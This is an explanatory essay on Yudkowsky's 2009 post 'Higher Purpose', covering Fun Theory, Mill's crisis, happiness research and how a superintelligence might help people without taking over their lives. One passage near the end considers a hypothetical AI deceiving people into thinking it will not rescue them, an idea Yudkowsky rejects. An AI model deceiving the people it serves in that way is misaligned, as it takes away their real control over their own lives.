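# Yudkowsky's "Higher Purpose": does altruistic purpose survive once a Friendly AI has solved the urgent problems?

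## The essay and the question it asks

*Higher Purpose* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He published it on 23 January 2009, near the end of a series of blog posts he called the Fun Theory Sequence. Many people find much of the meaning of their lives in helping others, and the help that matters most today goes to people in grave danger: old people dying of age, poor people going hungry, and humanity as a whole, which might go extinct. Yudkowsky asked whether altruists would still have anything to live for outside themselves if a machine far more intelligent than any human ended these dangers, and he thought they would.

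In January 2009 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and posted almost daily on the group blog Overcoming Bias. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson had debated, in a long series of posts, whether an AI with general intelligence could improve its own abilities very quickly. Regular readers had therefore already read many arguments about superintelligence when "Higher Purpose" appeared, which may be why Yudkowsky spends so little of the essay defending the premise that superintelligence is possible.

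The essay is now on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, but it predates the site. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009. He added his old posts to the new site, including this one.

### Friendly AI

The machine that solves the urgent problems is a Friendly AI. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Yudkowsky coined the term for superintelligent agents that reliably carry out human values. LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* defines it more loosely, by results, as a superintelligence that produces good outcomes and not harmful ones. The capital F signals a technical sense, which depends on the machine's goals and not on whether it is pleasant to talk to.

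In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early technical document, Yudkowsky treated benevolence as a design problem. He looked for the features and cognitive architecture that would produce it, and analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a person's. By early 2009 he considered the document obsolete, but he still held that designers must build friendliness in from the start, because he expected a powerful system with carelessly chosen goals to wipe out nearly everything people value. Since about 2015, researchers have mostly used the term "AI alignment" for this problem.

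*Higher Purpose* assumes that somebody has worked out how to build a Friendly AI, and that the AI fixes every fixable problem where a quick solution matters more than having humans find it. The essay is about what comes after that. Its argument doesn't depend on how likely this outcome is, so a reader who thinks Friendly AI improbable can still ask whether it would be good for the people who got it.

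### Fun Theory and Orwell's complaint

Fun Theory was Yudkowsky's attempt to say what would make life worth living in a much better future. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* dates the first posts to 16 and 17 December 2008 and lists typical questions, such as how much fun there is in the universe and whether anyone will ever run out of it. The complaint behind Fun Theory is a serious one, which Yudkowsky credited to George Orwell, among others.

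Orwell observed that "the Christian Heaven, as usually portrayed, would attract nobody". He said that writers on Heaven either admit they cannot describe it or fall back on gold, precious stones and endless hymn-singing. He also complained that the people in secular utopias have no spontaneous gaiety, a line that Yudkowsky (2009) passed on to would-be authors in *31 Laws of Fun*. Orwell thought these perfect worlds existed mainly to avoid fuss, and that many of his contemporaries had made it a conscious political aim to stay out of H. G. Wells's hygienic garden suburbs.

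Yudkowsky wanted an answer to this question for several reasons. One was that people may lose the will to work for any future at all if every picture of it looks like a dreadful place to live. He also saw critics using the prospect of eternal boredom to argue against research on longer lives, against cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and sometimes against the whole Enlightenment idea of progress. Philosophers had pointed out flaws in such arguments, but he thought it would be more effective to offer a counterexample by describing a very long and very safe life in which a person still had plenty to do. He also warned against daydreaming, advising people to think vaguely about the hopes of the future and spend most of their time in the present.

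Another reason had to do with what human beings value. Philosophers use the Greek word *eudaimonia* for a life that goes well as a whole, and a main claim of Fun Theory is that eudaimonia has many parts: love, learning, challenge, beauty and company as well as pleasure. A planner who picks out one part and maximises it will ruin the rest. The stock example is "wireheading", in which people stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains for ever and do nothing else. If that picture of value is right, then an AI with goals picked at random would almost certainly produce a worthless world, and even a well-meaning AI could go badly wrong by leaving something out. (Yudkowsky also had a use for Fun Theory against religion. Anyone who can describe a world better designed than this one, even by the standards of self-reliance and personal responsibility, has a reply to believers who say that God permits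 evil for the sake of such virtues.)

Altruism is a problem for Fun Theory because what Yudkowsky values in humanity has many parts, and altruism is one of those he wants to save. A future that met every other need but gave people no occasion to care about anyone but themselves would lack that part.

Yudkowsky used the word "eutopia", from the Greek for "good place", for a future that is really good to live in, unlike the utopias of literature, which are merely reassuring to hear about. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear "You'll never have to work again" but might be less happy about it two months later, so Yudkowsky told authors to picture the typical day of someone who has lived in the better world for a while. He also expected a eutopia to be unsettling. If Benjamin Franklin were brought to the present, he would find some things delightful and others horrifying, and Yudkowsky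 thought some of the changes that horrified him would be improvements. By the same reasoning, a future that a present-day reader finds wholly comfortable probably reflects a lack of imagination.

### The forerunner of 2002

Yudkowsky had already written about this subject in *Singularity Fun Theory*, a page on his own website dated 25 January 2002. The page now opens with a note that the later sequence has made it obsolete. "Singularity" here means the arrival of intelligence greater than human. Yudkowsky set out to show only that there is at least one kind of fun that never runs out and that a thoughtful person could accept, not that it is the best kind.

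Yudkowsky's candidate was emotional involvement in an endless supply of new problems. Working out the Rubik's Cube for the first time solves something deep, while solving another scrambled cube is at best relaxing. More intelligent minds tire of a puzzle sooner because they see more quickly that the next one is the same. But they can also understand puzzles that less intelligent minds can't. He guessed, based on the step from apes to humans, that greater intelligence opens up new problems faster than it makes old ones boring. He admitted he had no mathematics to prove it.

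The last part of the page is about love and altruism, and it already raises the problem in *Higher Purpose*. In a safe world, people may never be able to save a loved one's life, because their loved ones will never be in danger. Perhaps they won't be able to do anything for a loved one that the loved one couldn't do alone. Yudkowsky's solution in 2002 was to look for goals that a person badly wants to achieve but can achieve only with help, such as conquering a kingdom in the online game EverQuest. He saw that for the help to count as altruism in the full sense, failure would have to make the loved one unhappy. The better world would therefore need either to keep a little unhappiness or to adjust people's emotions until giving someone a large benefit felt as satisfying as averting a disaster. He hoped for a more elegant solution, and said he would not mind altruism becoming rare as long as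 everyone got the chance to perform at least one altruistic act.

By 2009 Yudkowsky had dropped the emotional engineering. In 2002 he was trying to make sure people would still have chances to help others. He now starts with a more basic question, how anyone comes to care about something outside themselves, and this changes what a solution has to provide.

### Its place in the sequence and the two posts behind it

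*Higher Purpose* is the last of the 26 posts listed in LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence*. The post listed just before it is "The Uses of Fun (Theory)", which Yudkowsky had posted three weeks earlier, on 2 January 2009, to explain what the project was for. Three days after *Higher Purpose*, he posted "31 Laws of Fun", a digest of the sequence for people who write about the future. Much of the sequence concerns what a person needs for their own life to go well, such as challenge, novelty and a future they can steer, while *Higher Purpose* is about what that person might care about beyond their own life.

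Yudkowsky labels it a follow-up to two older posts, and it's hard to see why he answers as he does without them.

The first is *Something to Protect* (30 January 2008), in which Yudkowsky argued that people become very good at reasoning only when something matters to them more than their pride in being reasonable. His example is a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, with a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Many people like the certainty of the first option. But suppose your daughter is one of the 500 and you don't know which. Her chance of survival is 80 per cent under the first option and 90 per cent under the second, and you now care more about those odds than about feeling principled. He added that people can't find a cause that affects them this way by looking for a "good cause", because they will come back with a cliché. *Higher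 Purpose* repeats this last point, along with a joke about people who choose a cause to match their personality, like living-room drapes. In 2009 Yudkowsky used the term "hedonic accessory" for a cause that someone takes up because having a cause feels good.

The second post, *Superhero Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007), warns against the opposite mistake of trying to prove one's sincerity by suffering. It compares a bulletproof superhero who rescues two hundred schoolchildren with a New York police officer who risks death to rescue three prostitutes. The superhero has done more good, although the officer has shown more courage. Yet the officer would be wrong to pass over the two hundred children to look braver, and a person who can save the world safely is no more heroic for choosing a dangerous way to do it. People who truly want to save lives keep looking for ways to save more of them while sacrificing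 less, so their virtue becomes less and less visible.

*Higher Purpose* uses this idea directly when Yudkowsky remarks that making oneself less happy in order to feel virtuous is no more a purpose outside oneself than taking up a cause to cheer oneself up. The idea also bears on the essay's larger subject, though he doesn't spell out the connection. A Friendly AI is about as safe a way to save the world as anyone could ask for, so by the standard of *Superhero Bias*, a real altruist should want the AI to do it, even if no human ever gets to be a hero again.

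### The question

Yudkowsky asks that altruist: "If you save everyone, have you obsoleted the will to save them?" He has already considered two replies. One is that an altruist should sooner step in front of a train than wish for more victims just to keep busy. The other is that the boredom of a few former altruists matters very little compared with the grief of a mother whose child is dying. He disputes neither, but they show only that the rescue should go ahead, which nobody in the essay doubts. They don't settle whether something of value is lost afterwards, or whether people who once cared about the world will become self-absorbed in a comfortable one.

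Some of the first readers were willing to accept the loss of altruistic purpose. One commenter on the essay saw no problem in letting altruism become obsolete. Another, Z. M. Davis, quoted Greg Egan's science-fiction story "Border Guards", according to which there will never be another Gandhi or Mandela, and this is a kind of loss, but the downtrodden had better things to do than serve as a backdrop for heroes. This is a good reply to anyone who would prolong misery for the sake of heroism, but Yudkowsky wasn't proposing that, and he wanted more than consolation for the loss.

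Yudkowsky argues that the dilemma is false. Altruists focus on emergencies now because the emergencies are so large, he says, and when these are gone there will still be friends and family to care about, and ideals such as truth, art and freedom. The only problems that will disappear are those so urgent that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine solves them.

Yudkowsky's argument for this answer first covers how people come to have a purpose, then what happens to it when the emergencies end. The second part depends heavily on the first. If people acquire a purpose for the good it does them, then a world without victims has too few purposes, and one might have to stage emergencies or alter brains to supply more, much as he had contemplated in 2002. If people instead come by their purposes through noticing things in the world and finding that they care, the only requirement is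 that the world still contain things worth noticing. He declined to discuss how it would feel to live without urgent problems, on the ground that nobody lives in that world yet. Fifteen years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a whole book to that question, *Deep Utopia*.

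## Why a purpose chosen for one's own happiness may fail

The first half of *Higher Purpose* is about people who take up a cause to make themselves happier. Yudkowsky grants that people with a purpose in life report being happier, but he presumes they would be just as happy if the purpose were misguided or even harmful, since only their belief in it seems to matter. Someone who took up a cause for the happiness therefore has a reason not to ask whether it does any good, because bad news would spoil the "warm glow of satisfaction you paid for". Their purpose also doesn't take them outside themselves, because they are pursuing it for their own benefit. Sacrificing more in order to feel virtuous would not solve these problems.

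In Yudkowsky's account, a real purpose begins almost by accident. Someone out walking sees an elderly woman, realises that a hundred thousand people die of old age every day, thinks what an awful way to die that is, and sets out to do something about it. The person does all this without wanting a purpose. Yudkowsky advises people to stop looking for one, pay attention to things outside themselves, notice when they care about them, and then work out how to be effective.

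A cause that someone adopts for their own happiness might fail in three ways. The person might not really care about those the cause is meant to help, the cause might do little to help them, or it might not even make the person happy. Yudkowsky argues directly that the person's concern is insincere. His point about the warm glow is an argument that the cause will be ineffective, but it only identifies a temptation not to check whether the cause does any good, and someone who never checks may still happen to support a good charity. He doesn't argue that the cause fails to bring happiness. If anything, he assumes that it succeeds, since otherwise the person would have no glow to protect by not checking.

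The idea that people miss happiness by aiming at it is much older than the essay, though, and is the one psychologists have tested most directly.

### Mill's crisis

John Stuart Mill described the problem in his *Autobiography* (1873). His father had brought him up to be a reformer, and Mill had come to identify his own happiness with improving the world. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he was working for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't be, and sank into a depression that lasted months.

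Mill had counted on the pursuit of his cause to make him happy, though he had not picked it like living-room drapes. This stopped working once he imagined the pursuit finished. He also wondered whether other people would still enjoy the pleasures of life if the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, with no need to struggle to keep those pleasures up. Yudkowsky asks nearly the same question about a world without emergencies.

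Mill still believed that happiness was the goal of life, but he decided that people reach it only by aiming at something else. He thought happy people have their minds "fixed on some object other than their own happiness", which could be the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind or even an art. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick later called this difficulty the paradox of hedonism.

Mill and Yudkowsky give similar advice for different reasons. For Mill, happiness is still the goal, and people reach it by aiming at something else. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that anyone who does this as a technique for becoming happy is still thinking about themselves. The technique probably does require people to forget, most of the time, why they adopted it.

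### Does having a purpose make people happier?

Yudkowsky wrote that purpose increases happiness, but most of the evidence is correlational. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* (2023), a synthesis of 171 findings from 75 studies, reports that people who see more meaning in their lives are considerably more satisfied with them. The news site PsyPost describes a meta-analysis in which Ouyang and Wang combined 278 studies of more than 250,000 people and found a moderate correlation between a greater sense of meaning and less depression.

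The association is therefore solid, but it could have several explanations. Satisfied people may find it easier to see their lives as meaningful, and the 2023 synthesis concludes that the influence runs in both directions. Some of the purpose questionnaires also come close to measuring happiness. On one item in the Purpose in Life test, people say whether their life is empty and full of despair or running over with exciting things, and an unhappy person will score low on it whatever their purposes are.

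These surveys also provide little evidence about *higher* purpose, because a person determined to get rich can truthfully report a sense of direction. The correlations don't rule out the view of billswift, a commenter on the essay, that a purpose needn't be altruistic or help anyone, and that serious study does just as well if it is hard enough to keep people from dwelling on themselves.

Yudkowsky's presumption that belief is enough is harder to check, because the surveys don't measure whether anyone's cause actually does good. According to the meta-analysis *Volunteering by Older Adults and Risk of Mortality*, Brown and her colleagues made a similar guess when they proposed that helping benefits the helper "whatever its effect on the recipient".

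Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. In *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020), researchers randomly assigned 712 students to buy something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, then asked how happy they were. Freethink's *Scientists scrutinize happiness research* lists spending on other people among the paths to happiness that held up in a review of recent, mostly rigorous experiments. People in such experiments give because a researcher told them to, so apparently a person can enjoy meeting a need without having stumbled on it themselves, although a good mood after one purchase is very different from a purpose in life.

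Looking for a purpose seems to be different from having one. The Meaning in Life Questionnaire, published by Michael Steger and his colleagues in 2006, separately scores how much meaning people find in their lives and how hard they are searching for it. Studies that use it tend to find that searchers are slightly less happy, although in more collectivist countries they tend to be happier. The 2023 synthesis found almost no link between pursuing meaning and life satisfaction. These findings only loosely fit Yudkowsky's advice to stop searching, because unhappy people have more reason to search in the first place.

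### Volunteers and their motives

If belief in the cause were all that mattered, a volunteer's reasons for helping should make no difference to the benefit. *Motives for Volunteering Are Associated With Mortality Risk in Older Adults* (Konrath, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues, 2012) tested a similar prediction about survival rather than happiness. The study used a long-running survey of people who had left high school in Wisconsin in 1957. In 2004, when most were in their mid-sixties, participants reported whether they had volunteered in the past ten years and how important various reasons for volunteering were to them. Some reasons concerned other people, such as compassion for those in need, while others concerned the volunteer, such as feeling better about oneself or escaping one's own troubles.

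Four years later, 4.3 per cent of the 2,384 non-volunteers had died, compared with 4.0 per cent of the 452 people who volunteered mainly for their own sake and 1.6 per cent of the 2,053 who volunteered mainly for others. The difference between the two groups of volunteers shrank but did not disappear when Konrath and colleagues controlled for education, wealth, health, personality and many other factors.

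This seems to support Yudkowsky's side of the argument, and even to go beyond his claim, since it suggests that self-regarding volunteers miss out on the benefit as well. But four per cent of 452 is only about 18 deaths. The measures of physical illness also dated from 1992, twelve years before the questions about motives, so someone who had fallen ill since then might have volunteered to escape their troubles and then died of the illness. Konrath and colleagues warn that unmeasured factors could explain the result.

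The categories don't match Yudkowsky's very well either. Konrath and colleagues classed volunteering because people close to you value community service as an other-oriented motive. The 200 volunteers who rated this kind of motive highest had the lowest death rate of all, 0.5 per cent, or one person. But volunteering for that reason is quite different from looking outward and noticing that something is wrong.

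Other research makes the contrast look less sharp. *Volunteering and health benefits in general adults* found that both self-oriented and other-oriented volunteering were associated with better health. The self-oriented kinds had their strongest link with physical health, and the other-oriented kinds with social well-being. The study classified volunteering by activity, not motive, so it doesn't contradict Konrath and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that self-interest is harmful.

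### Wanting to be happy

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) tested Mill's idea most directly in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, which uses his remark as its epigraph. They reasoned that people who value happiness highly set a high standard for it and feel disappointed when they fall short. That disappointment makes them less happy, so it undermines the goal itself. Disappointment doesn't undermine most other goals in this way. For example, a student who is unhappy about a grade can still get a good one next time.

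Mauss and colleagues first surveyed 59 women from the Denver area. Among those with less stress, the women who valued happiness most had worse moods, lower life satisfaction and more symptoms of depression. The highly stressed women showed no such link. The researchers then ran an experiment with 69 women. Half read a fake newspaper article about the benefits of happiness, and the other half read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched either a happy film clip, in which a figure skater wins a gold medal, or a sad one about a man whose wife suddenly dies. The women who had read about happiness enjoyed the happy clip less than the others, apparently because they were disappointed with their own reactions. The sad clip affected both groups about equally.

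In both studies, the harm appeared only when things were going well. If this held generally, it would be a problem for anyone hoping to pursue happiness directly in a world without emergencies. But the key comparison in the experiment involved only 35 women, and later studies have mostly repeated the survey, not the experiment. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people in Belgium and again found that those who valued happiness more were less satisfied and more depressed, though the links were weaker. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, linked valuing happiness with negative feelings but not with the other two measures of well-being. Hansenne also cites a comparison of countries in which valuing happiness went with lower well-being in the United States, had no clear link with it in Germany,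 and went with higher well-being in Russia and East Asia.

The best explanation so far of what goes wrong comes from *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* by Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), a team that again included Mauss. They argued that the original questionnaire had mixed up wanting to be happy with worrying about whether one is happy enough. Across three samples totaling 772 people, worrying had a correlation of about −0.44 with well-being, while wanting had almost none (−0.05). The worriers also reported more disappointment with their own feelings during good events. The evidence is correlational, and Zerwas and colleagues say that it cannot establish causes.

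If they are right, taking up a cause in the hope of being happier does no harm as long as the person doesn't keep checking whether it is working. It may even help. Hansenne found that people who plan their days around things they expect to enjoy are happier than average, and choosing a cause to suit one's personality seems similar. None of these studies followed people who adopted an altruistic cause for their own happiness, so Mill's view remains plausible but unproven for the case Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky's charges of insincerity and ineffectiveness don't depend on Mill's view.

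### Objections from the comments

The commenters on Yudkowsky's essay mostly disputed the charge of insincerity. One of them, Consumatopia, argued that where a purpose came from doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether a scientist got a hypothesis from an irrational belief. By this reasoning, someone who became an altruist because they liked the idea of being one now has real altruism.

This seems right, and it means Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that wanting a purpose only leads people back to themselves. Plenty of people must have started volunteering because they were lonely and ended up caring about the people they met. The motive that matters is the one they have now, and Yudkowsky's own argument about the glow provides a fairly good test of it. Suppose a volunteer hears that their charity achieves nothing. Someone who cares about the people it serves will want to know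 whether this is true and will look for a better charity if it is, whereas someone who volunteers for the glow would rather not have heard.

Tyrrell McAllister quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose standard answer to questions about the secret of happiness was to find something more important than oneself and dedicate one's life to it. McAllister thought this escaped the criticism, because something more important than you can still include you, as the future of the human race does. McAllister is right that altruists needn't leave themselves out, since someone who wants to cure ageing will grow old too. But Dennett was answering a question about how to be happy, and a person who dedicates their life to the human race for that reason is still treating it as a means to their own happiness.

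Jeffrey Soreff was more worried about the causes themselves. He wrote that so many of them have turned out to contain "purple kool-aid", an allusion to the 1978 mass poisoning at Jonestown, that it might be better to find a way to get the pleasure without adopting a cause. This is sensible for someone who only wants the pleasure. If believing in a cause is enough to produce it, as Yudkowsky presumes, then a harmful cause feels as good as a useful one, and the believer has a motive not to find out which they have joined. But Soreff's suggestion doesn't help someone who wants fewer people to die of old age, because that person wasn't after the pleasure.

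An anonymous commenter made a simpler complaint, that Yudkowsky is too hard on people who do good because it feels good, and who could instead be spending their time and money on video games. Yudkowsky nearly concedes this at the end of the essay.

### "Get your licks in now"

After explaining why altruists would still have something to care about once the emergencies were over, Yudkowsky surprisingly advises anyone who wants to save a life or help a great many people, and to have "that memory for yourself, later", to do it now. If all goes well, he says, a time will come when nobody in civilisation needs help as badly as dozens of people one now passes on the street.

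This sounds like what Yudkowsky objected to at the start, treating victims as a supply of something the rescuer needs. He admits that it "is not the purest motive" but defends it as useful, which he says is what counts in the present world. He also says that people who worry whether their motives are high enough are thinking about themselves again.

Whether Yudkowsky contradicts himself depends on which complaint he cares about most. If it is insincerity, he does, because he is now recruiting people by offering them something for themselves. If it is ineffectiveness, he is much closer to being consistent. People can get a warm glow just from believing they have helped, but they can't have a true memory of saving someone's life unless they saved it. Wanting the memory to be true therefore gives them a reason to check their results that wanting the glow does not. They could still do less good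 than they might, since someone who wants such memories may prefer rescuing one person directly to saving a dozen by donating money.

In the comments, Aleksei Riikonen took the advice to an extreme by suggesting a web page to persuade clever egotists to save up "good guy points" instead of money. He reasoned that in a happy world that lasts for billions of years, almost nothing will be scarce except credit for having helped before it began. He said historians would study the short period before utopia in every detail, and that there would probably be high-score tables. Nick Tarleton replied that the points might be unnecessary, because an egoist who cares enough about the distant future already has a selfish reason to help make it good for everybody.

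Riikonen's egotists would be completely insincere, but they might do a lot of good. They would expect the historians to check their work, so believing that it did good wouldn't be enough. But once the emergencies were over, there would be no more points to win, and they would have no reason to do anything for anyone. A person who had helped because they cared about other people would still care about them.

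## What is left to care about when the emergencies are over

An altruist would still have to find something to do for others once the emergencies are over. Yudkowsky ranks causes by scope (how many people are in trouble) multiplied by severity (how bad the trouble is). Today's emergencies score so high on both that altruists may never get to anything else.

But a ranking only determines what an altruist should do first. A friend's disappointment after a failed audition ranks far below a famine, yet it would matter just as much if there were no famines, and more people would have time for it. That is why Yudkowsky thinks it is a false dilemma that altruists must either have victims to help or become self-absorbed.

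The second-to-last law in *31 Laws of Fun* adds common projects, shared goals and "outside minds" to the friends, family, truth, art and freedom that Yudkowsky lists in "Higher Purpose". In the last law, he forbids novelists to fall back on a Dark Lord who is about to invade and kill everybody. They have to find something "slightly less awful" for their characters to care about, and so show that people in no danger of death can still lead interesting lives. He adds that life will never become boringly easy for their characters as long as they can make things difficult for each other.

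### Whether the rest would seem trivial

This establishes that there would be things to care about, but former rescuers might not care about them. John Stuart Mill lost interest in his own life when he imagined all his reforms complete. In the comments, Z. M. Davis quoted Greg Egan's story *Border Guards* (1999) to defend a world without heroes, but one of the story's characters reacts even worse than Mill did.

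Margit, a mathematician more than 7,500 years old, remembers the time before people abolished death. When she and her friend Grace were young, they survived six months as prisoners of a murderer and swore that nobody would ever be able to do such things again. They later opened up new universes for people to live in, while others made the human mind almost indestructible. Margit and Grace laughed at the "tragedians", who complained that the coming age would have no martyrs, saints or revolutionaries. Margit still believes that a cause can't be worth dying for unless it is also worth winning. But once Grace had everything she had hoped for, whatever remained seemed trivial to her, and she killed herself.

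Margit thinks Grace was wrong. She believes the fight against death was worthwhile only because death would have ended peace, beauty and happiness, and the new world has plenty of these. Jamil, the man she tells this to, was born into that world. He spends five days a week on mathematics, with no prospect of discovering anything new, and the other two with his friends. When he finds Margit wailing in his kitchen, he does what he can to comfort her.

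The story makes it easy to believe that the loss would mainly affect people who had built their lives around the struggle, and that later generations would hardly feel it, though a story isn't evidence of how people would react. Vroman, the commenter who was content to let altruism become obsolete, could presumably accept that. But Jamil's altruism isn't obsolete, because Margit needs comforting and he has no superintelligence at hand that would do it better.

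### Which problems the AI should fix

In Yudkowsky's world people would have a Friendly AI, so it matters which problems it would leave alone. His rule is that it should fix every fixable problem where speed matters more than having people find the solution. He offers this as the AI's purpose, not necessarily as the criterion it would use to make decisions.

The rule compares the harm a problem does before people solve it with the value of their solving it themselves. Suppose the problem does harm *h* each day, people would need *T* days longer than the AI to solve it, and a human solution is worth *V*. The AI should step in when *h* × *T* is greater than *V*. If people would never solve the problem, *T* has no limit, and even a slight daily harm eventually outweighs the value of leaving it to them.

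The case of a dying child is easy because the harm is so great that a doctor's satisfaction in finding the cure counts for almost nothing against it. Elsewhere in the sequence, Yudkowsky imagined someone who has spent twenty years working on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends, when an alien superintelligence offers to sell them a cure for thirty dollars. He thought the researcher should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs any fun in solving the problem.

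An unproved theorem usually harms nobody, and mathematicians enjoy discovering why it is true, so a Friendly AI should probably not reveal the proof unless engineers need the theorem for something urgent. One of Yudkowsky's 31 Laws of Fun is that telling people truths they haven't yet discovered does not always help them.

A quarrel between friends does some harm, but not usually enough to need a superintelligence's help. Unlike the theorem, it is also something the AI couldn't fully solve. The AI could tell each friend what to say, but the quarrel ends only when they forgive each other, and neither may want an apology that a machine composed. Yudkowsky also thinks that other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and that reducing the need to deal with them would make life poorer. But if one friend is about to seriously hurt the other, the AI should step in, as it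 would for the dying child.

### Being useful when a machine could do better

Yudkowsky expects people in the better world to keep looking for what needs doing, "thinking more of effectiveness than of emotional benefits". But the most effective way to help anyone would be to ask the AI. Sincere altruists, who want to know whether their work does any good, would learn that a machine could do all of it better, and they might still care about other people but be of no use to them.

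Two commenters suggested what altruists could do instead. Haig2 pointed out that altruism includes making people happier as well as ending their suffering, and imagined that the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children, would grow rapidly and have repeat customers. This doesn't help much, since an AI could grant the wishes faster. Abigail's suggestion is more promising. Abigail enjoyed serving others and thought this could continue without anyone in danger, for example by "merely singing something simple acceptably" and giving one person a moment's pleasure. An AI would sing better, but the listener may still prefer to hear a friend.

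In the essay, Yudkowsky says only that the urgent problems are those where it makes no difference who solves them. He explains in earlier posts why he thinks it can matter who solves other problems.

*Amputation of Destiny* is about the Culture, the rich and peaceful civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years, and superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. The Culture can satisfy every desire at home except the urge not to feel useless, so it looks for less advanced civilisations and interferes in their history for their own good. Banks writes that these good works are the only justification for the pleasant lives its people lead.

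Yudkowsky calls it an unstable moral position to justify the Culture's way of life by its good works. Rescuing people is a task to finish as fast as possible, so it can't give life a lasting meaning, and if the only point of life were to eliminate suffering, eliminating life would achieve it. Either the Culture's way of life is good enough to need no further justification, or it has to change. In any case, the good works can't justify the human citizens, because he thinks they would only be filling "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". He makes a similar complaint about C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch, although as far as Yudkowsky can see, Aslan could have done it without them.

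Yudkowsky takes the objection about usefulness seriously, but he rejects the obvious solution of giving people jobs that make them feel needed. He proposes either keeping superintelligences off the "playing field" where people live or giving people emotions that let them tolerate being overshadowed. He generally preferred changing environments to changing minds. He also hoped that people would gradually grow into Minds themselves. One reader objected that at least one of six billion people would want to do this immediately, and would then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as an AI would. The AI could hold that person back, but the reader found it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others weren't ready for it.

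### The million-dollar example

It isn't obvious how something so powerful could stay off the playing field and still help. Yudkowsky's most precise answer is in *Free to Optimize*, where he imagines an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the full $1,000,000, so you would have ended up with the same amount either way.

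Now suppose that the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000, whatever you are going to earn, and leaves you to it. If you then earn $999,750, you finish with $1,999,750. Here is how the two policies compare for different levels of effort:

| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up | Total after a flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

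The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet it interferes less with your life, because every dollar you earn still adds to your total. Philosophers would call the total counterfactually dependent on your work, meaning it would have been different if you had acted differently.

One could object that the AI hands over its $250 and leaves, so anyone who then stops working will have only $250. Yudkowsky answers that the AI chose the sum by predicting your decision, and a different decision would have brought a different gift. He accepts an odd consequence of this. If an AI gave you $1,000,000 because it had calculated that this would bring you to exactly $1,999,750, it would be controlling the result as tightly as the AI that tops you up, even though it did only what the generous AI did. Readers suggested, less mysteriously, that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had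 worked more or less hard, and whether the result would have changed in proportion to your effort.

Yudkowsky's example is about steering your own life, but it also applies to helping other people. If an AI keeps your friend at a fixed level of contentment, you achieve nothing by cooking her dinner, because she would have been just as content without it. But if the AI has given her health and security and then left her alone, she is better off for the dinner, because the AI isn't going to cook her one, even though it could cook a better one. I think the best reply to the objection about effectiveness is that you don't have to be the best possible helper to be useful, as long as your help makes a difference that nobody else was going to make.

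Yudkowsky also considered whether an AI could pretend that it wasn't going to help. People who expect a rescue may stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do, and a clever enough AI might prevent this by deceiving them. He rejected the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

### Better rules and no meddling

His own proposal came from thinking about why courts follow precedent. He was surprised to learn that they do it to make the law predictable enough for people to plan their lives around, rather than out of respect for the past, as he had assumed. Gravity is predictable in the same way. People know that it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they learn to use it rather than pray for it to ignore their aeroplane. An AI could likewise give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and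 otherwise keep out of their lives. Yudkowsky didn't insist that this was the best solution, only that any alternative should be at least as good.

One reader suspected that the improved rules would be too complicated for this. Doing what people want might require something like a mind to apply the rules, and people would then be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that judges also think in complicated ways, but people can predict judges because they think in similar ways. He conceded that minds smarter than ours would be harder to predict. That is a reason to keep such minds from meddling, but it doesn't show that simple rules would be enough.

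The proposal also seems to conflict with the rule about urgent problems. An AI that steps in whenever a child is dying is a meddling god, even if every parent would welcome it. The best solution is to build safety into the world itself. In Egan's story, people don't need a guardian to save them from murderers, since everyone has backups and murder is practically impossible. This fits Yudkowsky's advice in *31 Laws of Fun* to rely on choosing good rules at the start rather than constantly adjusting individual lives.

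Yudkowsky uses video games to explain why it is good for people to do things that a machine could do better. Players don't want a game to get easier until all they do is stare at a screen with the words "YOU WIN". With some goals, such as curing cancer, only the result matters, but in a race it also matters that the runners use their own strength and could have lost. He thought anything people could live for in the long run would have to be good to pursue as well as to achieve.

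The argument is more convincing for running than for altruism. A runner who turns down a lift gives up only her own convenience, but if the AI leaves your friend's problem alone so that you can have the experience of solving it, your friend has the problem for longer. Wanting that is uncomfortably close to wanting victims. Leaving the problem to you is much easier to defend if your friend would also rather get the help from you, which is probably true of the dinner but probably not of a toothache.

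### Problems left unfixed on purpose

Yudkowsky says in *31 Laws of Fun* that not everything in a better world should be easy, but that nothing should be pointlessly and hopelessly frustrating. He was also inclined to keep some pain. People might still get a painful blister from touching a hot stove, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they glanced away for two seconds.

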